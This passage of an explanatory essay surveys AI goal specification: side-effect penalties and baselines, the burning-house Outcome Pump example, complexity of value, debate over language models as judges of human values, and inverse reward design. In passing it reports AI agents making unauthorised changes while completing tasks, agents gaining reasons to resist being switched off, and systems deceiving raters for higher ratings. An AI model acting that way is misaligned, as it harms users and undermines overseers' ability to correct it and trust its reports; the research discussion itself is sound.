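The stepwise baseline removes the reason to undo the rescue. The robot is penalized for the woman's survival only once, when it carries her out. After that, doing nothing leaves her alive, so taking her back would itself be a change. But that penalty still counts against rescuing her in the first place. Doing nothing may also be a dangerous standard of comparison in the middle of a task. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the robot stood still halfway down a burning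 staircase, the woman it is carrying would die, so dropping her down the stairs would hardly count as a change.

The stepwise baseline can also remove an agent's reason to correct a mistake. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. A rescue robot might likewise leave open a door that feeds air to the fire.

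For this reason they recommended running the baseline from the beginning of the task, although the 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise version. They also replaced the penalty with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. The agent gets credit for a task only to the extent that an imaginary agent that had followed the baseline could complete it too. This removes any reason to seize the sushi, because nobody could use it later in the baseline either. In the burning house, tasks that require the mother to be alive also earn no credit, so this part of the reward is the same whether she lives or dies. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the default may be bad, reasoning that the agent did not cause it.

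To stop the agent from undoing its work, they suggested rewarding it in every state in which the task is complete, so the robot would lose reward by carrying the mother back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the harm the agent does after finishing. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved, because the existing baselines either allowed all of it or prevented even the useful kind, such as closing the door.

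Recent designs often count only harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only negative changes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference action that the designer can choose in advance or take from an existing policy. If the reference action were a careful rescue instead of doing nothing, the mother's death in an explosion would count as harm, but the designer would need to know what a careful rescue looked like. AUP with the stepwise baseline failed the off-switch test when it counted only losses. The absolute measure, which penalises gains as well as losses, gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone, but it also penalises the mother's survival.

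It also matters whose abilities the penalty protects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that AUP and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options. An elderly woman's death might barely reduce what a robot could do, while a break in the robot's own arm would affect nearly every goal it had.

The weight of the penalty also remains hard to choose. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically, making the agent more cautious after each observed failure and less cautious after safe actions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids a trade-off by ranking an AUP-based form of low impact above the task. This makes the baseline even more important, because a strict ranking favours doing nothing over a rescue that counts as having even slightly more impact.

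### Side effects of language-model agents

Researchers now find unwanted side effects in agents that do office work or write software. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for cases where a coding agent completes an innocent task but also does unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. A user who sees that the task is finished may not look for the damage.

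*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this in 201 simulated office tasks with 11 frontier models. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. The risk was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% in tasks that were difficult for other reasons, such as connections between different tools. The test defines a side effect as a change the user didn't authorise, rather than any difference from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. By that standard, the mother's survival is not a side effect, because the user asked for it. But somebody has to define the limits of each request, which is easier for a calendar and a set of files than for a burning street.

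Penalising harm directly has had some success with language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced its rate among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. The results suggest that automatic feedback about errors can instead help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do so.

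## Whether a safe request must contain all human values

Bans, vetoes and penalties for side effects all try to make up for something that a request leaves out. Yudkowsky doubts that a safe request can leave anything out. With a device as powerful as the Outcome Pump, he concludes, there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". His argument has three premises:

1. People value many things, and these don't reduce to one or two basic ones.
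2. Any of these things may bear on the route that the machine takes to the goal.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which of them will.

He supports the first premise with questions that seem unrelated to fires. Would it be worth saving the mother if doing so destroyed every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor, including everyone's memories of it? Would the answer change if she had a terminal illness and eighteen months to live? Most people could answer, but they couldn't derive their answer from a rule such as "save lives".

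A mistake in biology illustrates the third premise. Some early biologists expected that if evolution favoured groups with small populations, animals would hold back from breeding. They had considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. This is obvious in hindsight, because an animal that eats others leaves more offspring than one that gives up chances to breed.

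The Open-Source Wish Project tried to write wishes with no loopholes. Yudkowsky opens his essay with an extract from its *Wish For Immortality 1.1*, which asks for protection from any illness that causes disability for "more than ten days consecutively or fifteen days in any year", and for a body "containing my current mental state". A literal genie could take the second request to mean that the wisher must never learn anything new. Yudkowsky considers the project futile, except as an illustration of how not to think about genies.

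### Description length

Yudkowsky measures the size of a person's values by their *Kolmogorov complexity*. For any piece of data *x*,

K(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x

A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The complexity of all the judgements a person would make is finite, because a brain is finite, but it could still be very large.

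Complexity of value is the claim that no short description captures what humans want. Arbital's *Complexity of value* limits the claim to an AI that must act well without further information from people, so its preferences must be complete when its designers finish it. The entry quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these look like means to others, as freedom often makes people happier. But a powerful machine that cared only about happiness would have better ways to produce it than freedom, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

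Arbital adds that values may be fragile as well as complex. Suppose an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and a machine has 950 of them. If the missing 50 contain the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the happiness, the machine may produce none of the value instead of 95% of it.

Arbital doubts that a shorter definition exists, mainly because of a counting argument. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ programs of 990 bytes or fewer. Fewer than one string in 10²⁴ can therefore be produced by a program at least ten bytes shorter than itself. This argument would be decisive if human values were a random string, but evolution and culture produced them and may have left a pattern. Arbital accepts that nobody has a single proof that rules out every simple theory of value. It relies partly on the poor record of past attempts,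 such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure.

A short description could also exist but be useless. Arbital describes a hypothetical small program that re-runs entire evolutionary histories until it finds a species similar to humanity. The program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way.

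A million-bit description would fit in a 125-kilobyte file, smaller than most photographs, so storage is unlikely to be the difficulty. But somebody has to know what to put in the file, and the user outside the burning building has only a few minutes to enter it.

Arbital contrasts values with factual knowledge, which has a simple core of preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Evolution selected people for their ability to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and the same ability later helped them build rockets. If values have no such core, a machine that handles several moral problems well may still fail on the next one.

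### Whether every value has to go in

Even if all three premises are true, Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Each value may matter in some possible rescue, but they need not all matter in this one. Bach's fugue, for example, is relevant to the fire only if some possible way of carrying out the rescue would destroy the last copies of it.

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the machine's chosen route violates value *i*, which the request leaves out. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that the route violates none of the omitted values is

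P = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For a request that omits 100 values, each with the same probability, this gives:

| Probability that the route violates each omitted value | Chance that it violates none of them |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A request can therefore leave out a lot and still be fairly safe, as long as the machine is unlikely to take a route that affects what was left out. Such routes become more likely as the machine considers stranger plans. Their likelihood also depends on the task, and Yudkowsky thinks the problem is worse for wishes that are "longer-term or wider-range" than a rescue. His third premise supports a more modest conclusion, that a user who doesn't know how likely these routes are can't be confident that a short request is safe.

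Firefighters are a counterexample to the stronger conclusion. They rescue people whose religion, politics and tastes they don't share. Callers give them an address without having to spell out a complete morality, and the firefighters still don't blow up the house to get people out.

One reply is that firefighters share far more of the caller's values than they reject. They also want the mother alive, unburned and not terrified, and their disagreements with the caller rarely matter during a rescue. Another is that firefighters consider only a few plans, nearly all of which people have used before. If shared values are the main reason firefighters are safe to ask, a machine with most human values might remain safe as it became more powerful. But if the main reason is that they consider so few plans, a firefighter with the powers of the Outcome Pump could be dangerous too.

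In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws an uncomfortable conclusion from the second possibility. Yudkowsky has argued that a future in which people replay one perfect experience for ever, without boredom, would be worthless, and that contact with reality is similarly essential. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such futures. If a machine with slightly wrong values would ruin everything, it seems that these friends would too, given the same power. A person who took this seriously enough would trust nobody else's values, and eventually not even the values they themselves might hold after reading another book.

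Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He expects many people to do far better than a machine with arbitrary goals. But anyone who agrees has to explain why small differences between people are less dangerous than small differences between people and machines. One possible explanation is that people's values might converge if they thought for long enough, though Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that the general claim that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values ends in disaster may be too strong, since he notes that the argument for it isn't conclusive.

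He also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that run along the same track before they separate. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor, but with unlimited power they would build very different worlds. Different moral systems agree about an ordinary rescue, but they might disagree about a rescue that could use any event physics allows.

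### Knowing what people want, and wanting it

A machine could know all of a person's values and still not act on them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI summed up this idea in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. His genie is an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. By then it understands human values much better than its programmers did when they wrote its goal, but it still pursues that goal. The programmers can't simply tell it to adopt better values once it understands them, because they would have to code that instruction too, before the machine could work out what they meant.

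*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a post on GreaterWrong, illustrates the same distinction with a machine that is programmed to "make humans happy" and puts everybody on a dopamine drip. On the view the post attributes to Yudkowsky, when people protest, the machine updates its beliefs and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It does not change its behaviour, because its programmers never gave it the goal of doing what they want.

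A rescue robot could likewise predict that the explosion would horrify the user and still cause it, because the distance rule doesn't refer to that prediction.

### Language models as a source of human judgement

Predictions of human judgement would be more useful if designers could read them and build a goal from them. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made this much easier than MIRI's earlier writing suggested. He separates two tasks:

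- write down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would
- make an AI care about maximising that function.

Barnett read MIRI's researchers as saying that both were hard. GPT-4 seemed to him to be on the way to solving the first, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that designers would soon be able to show a model an outcome and ask whether it was good or bad. This would take more than understanding, since a machine that understood people's values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gave its ratings openly.

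One of Barnett's examples is a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task. Yudkowsky's essay refers to the judgements "you would make", so Barnett also thought that a function that matched an ordinary person's judgement should count as adequate.

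Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have difficulty predicting what a person would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it prefers. In his May 2024 note on the burning-house essay, he makes the same distinction and complains that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values.

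Barnett replied that he had never claimed otherwise, and his post says so several times. He was writing about a function people could use, which goes beyond a prediction inside a machine but doesn't require the machine to care. The two men were partly arguing about different things, and their dispute over who had said what does little to show whether Barnett's function would make machines safer.

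Description length makes the remaining disagreement clearer. Let *V* be a person's values and *M* a language model, and let K(V | M) be the length of the shortest program that produces *V* when it can consult *M*. Then, apart from a small constant,

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M)

Human values can be as complex as Yudkowsky says, which makes K(V), the length of their shortest description, large. K(V | M), the length of their shortest description given a model M, can still be small because the model has already learned most of the detail from human writing. A commenter on Barnett's post illustrated this with a short piece of code that sends GPT the question of what is good.

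Another commenter objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody would regard this as progress on AI safety. Others thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone lacks context and thinks too slowly to advise on every decision, while a language model built into the machine could use the machine's knowledge and keep up with it.

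Suppose the user could connect such a model to the Outcome Pump. The model reads a description of each future, and the device keeps only the futures that the model rates as good. An ordinary explosion would fail this test. But suppose, using invented figures, that there is a one-in-a-million chance of a bad future that the model would wrongly rate as good. If a good rescue has a base probability of 10%, the device will select one of these mistakes about once in 100,000 uses. If a good rescue has a base probability of one in ten million, mistakes are ten times as likely as rescues, and the device will select one 91% of the time. A model that judges futures about as well as a person does could therefore be good enough when a rescue is likely but quite inadequate when it is unlikely.

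A robot that planned its own actions might also look for mistakes in the model's judgement, since these would offer an easy way to get a high rating. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly warns that a system more powerful than GPT-4 might be able to get better ratings by deceiving the people who give them. It accepts that GPT-4 itself typically carries out instructions as intended.

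Some commenters on Barnett's post questioned whether anyone can separate knowing from wanting in present models. One asked how people could be so sure that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Another accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but thought safety required them to care *robustly*, which meant having no competing concerns, applying the preferences correctly in new situations, and keeping to them under much stronger optimisation. That commenter would be more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, make models that nobody could trick into dropping their guardrails.

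A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated the point as a claim about behaviour. People who discussed AI safety around 2015 often imagined a machine that would follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme. He wrote that language models usually act on what the user meant.

More recent results support "usually" but not "always". The office agents described earlier mostly kept to what the user had authorised, but they were most likely to overstep when instructions were ambiguous and they had to supply conditions the user had never stated.

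With robots, it also matters what designers ask the language model to produce. GPT-5 may be able to describe how people treat packages, but the simulated humanoid that threw one was trained only with the reward formula GPT-5 wrote. Feedback from video led to better formulas, so judging a specific behaviour may be easier than writing a rule for it in advance, as the user outside the burning building would also find.

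### Leaving the values unwritten

Yudkowsky's alternative to a very long wish is a genie that shares all the user's standards of judgement. The user could tell it, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", or say nothing, since it would already want to save the mother. The wish can be short because the genie already has the standards that the user would have to spell out for the Outcome Pump, which has none.

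When MinibearRex (2011) reposted the essay on LessWrong, a reader suggested using the first wish to make the genie share the user's "entire decision criterion" for all later wishes. But the genie would have to interpret the first wish before it shared the user's standards. It would need a way to find those standards in the user's brain or behaviour and separate them from the user's mistakes and bad habits.

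Some approaches tell the machine how to find out what people value instead of listing the values. Arbital calls these "meta" solutions and excludes them from its claim about complexity. The machine might ask about anything ambiguous, or model what the user means by a request. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, it would act on what people would want, roughly speaking, if they knew more and had thought longer. A rule for learning values could be much shorter than a full description of the values. But another Arbital entry, which Barnett quotes, reports that as of 2017 critics had immediately found fatal flaws in every formal proposal for such a rule.

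A commenter on Arbital's entry doubted that the complexity of values makes much practical difference, because designers would need an indirect method even if everyone wanted only to produce as much diamond as possible. Nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one written definition of that goal. The reply was that complexity still matters for small tasks. If human values are hard to specify, it may be difficult even to have a machine paint all the cars pink without also filling the galaxies with pink cars.

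Designers could also write out the values in ordinary language and rely on the machine to interpret them. Frankena's list takes only a paragraph, but an item such as "just distribution of goods and evils" is useful only to a reader who already has some idea of justice. Soares criticised this approach in his 2017 talk, arguing that safety-critical software depends on precision and that developers should begin with goals of limited scope before they try to solve all of morality. Language models have weakened his objection, because they can interpret a vague sentence much better than the software of 2017 could. But a designer who relies on a language model has to test its interpretation as well as the written values, because two models could act differently on the same sentence.

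### The stated goal as evidence

A machine can also treat a request as evidence of what its author wants, and stay uncertain about the rest. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and expects it to cross dirt paths and lawns. Her reward function favours speed and penalises driving on grass, but she never thinks of lava. If the robot encounters lava, its terrain software produces a meaningless classification, the reward function gives this an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive in.

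Alice tested her reward function only in places without lava. A function that also penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so her choice is no evidence of whether she minds lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" will usually infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, a robot has to consider which other reward functions Alice could have chosen that would have worked equally well in the tests.

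Let *w* be a possible set of true weights for the features of the world, such as time, grass and lava. Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in the test environment. The robot then calculates

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is how plausible *w* was beforehand and β is how good the robot takes Alice to be at designing rewards. Z(w) corrects for weights that would give a high score to almost any behaviour.

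Now suppose that a designer tests the distance rule only in buildings where nobody can die. The tests can't distinguish a true reward that ignores death from one that subtracts 1,100 points for it. Using the earlier distances, the robot's options score as follows:

| Possible true reward | Carry her 30 metres | Cause the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Death doesn't matter | 30 | 100 |
| Death costs 1,100 points | 30 | −1,000 |

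Uncertainty alone may not save her. If the robot starts out 95% sure that death doesn't matter, the explosion has an expected score of

(0.95 × 100) + (0.05 × −1,000) = 45

and beats the rescue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot cautious. It judges each plan by the worst score that any plausible reward gives it, so the rescue wins by 30 to −1,000.

Inverse reward design was tested on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no information about its value. In a harder version, it received only a set of 50 numbers for each square, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. In both versions, cautious robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. In another test, two sensors whose readings had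 always matched during training gave conflicting readings for some squares. The literal robot went to squares that one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot chose a target that both sensors identified. All the methods did worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target before the robot began to plan.

Inverse reward design offers a way around Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the request can omit a value without the machine treating that value as zero. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would avoid even a giant pot of gold. If no ambulance appeared in training, a rescue robot might refuse to put the mother in one. The robot's behavior also depends on what it compares its plans with. In one version of the method, it compares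 them with its initial state, and stays where it is when it is very unsure about the rewards. Staying put is sensible near lava, but a rescue robot that did so at a fire would leave the mother in the burning building.

The method also works only if the robot's list of possible rewards includes something close to the true one. If Alice's robot described terrain only by its colour, probably no reward on the list would express what she wanted. Likewise, a rescue robot whose features included position but not life could not represent the user's wish that the mother be alive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only rewards that are weighted sums of features, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of possible true rewards over which the robot can calculate probabilities.

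More evidence about the true reward can reduce the need for caution. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot treats them all as evidence about a single true reward. One of those environments could be a building with a gas leak, if the designer thought of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to correcting badly specified goals. A user outside the fire could tell the robot in one word whether the mother has to be alive, but the robot would first have to choose that question from all the others it could ask while the building burned.
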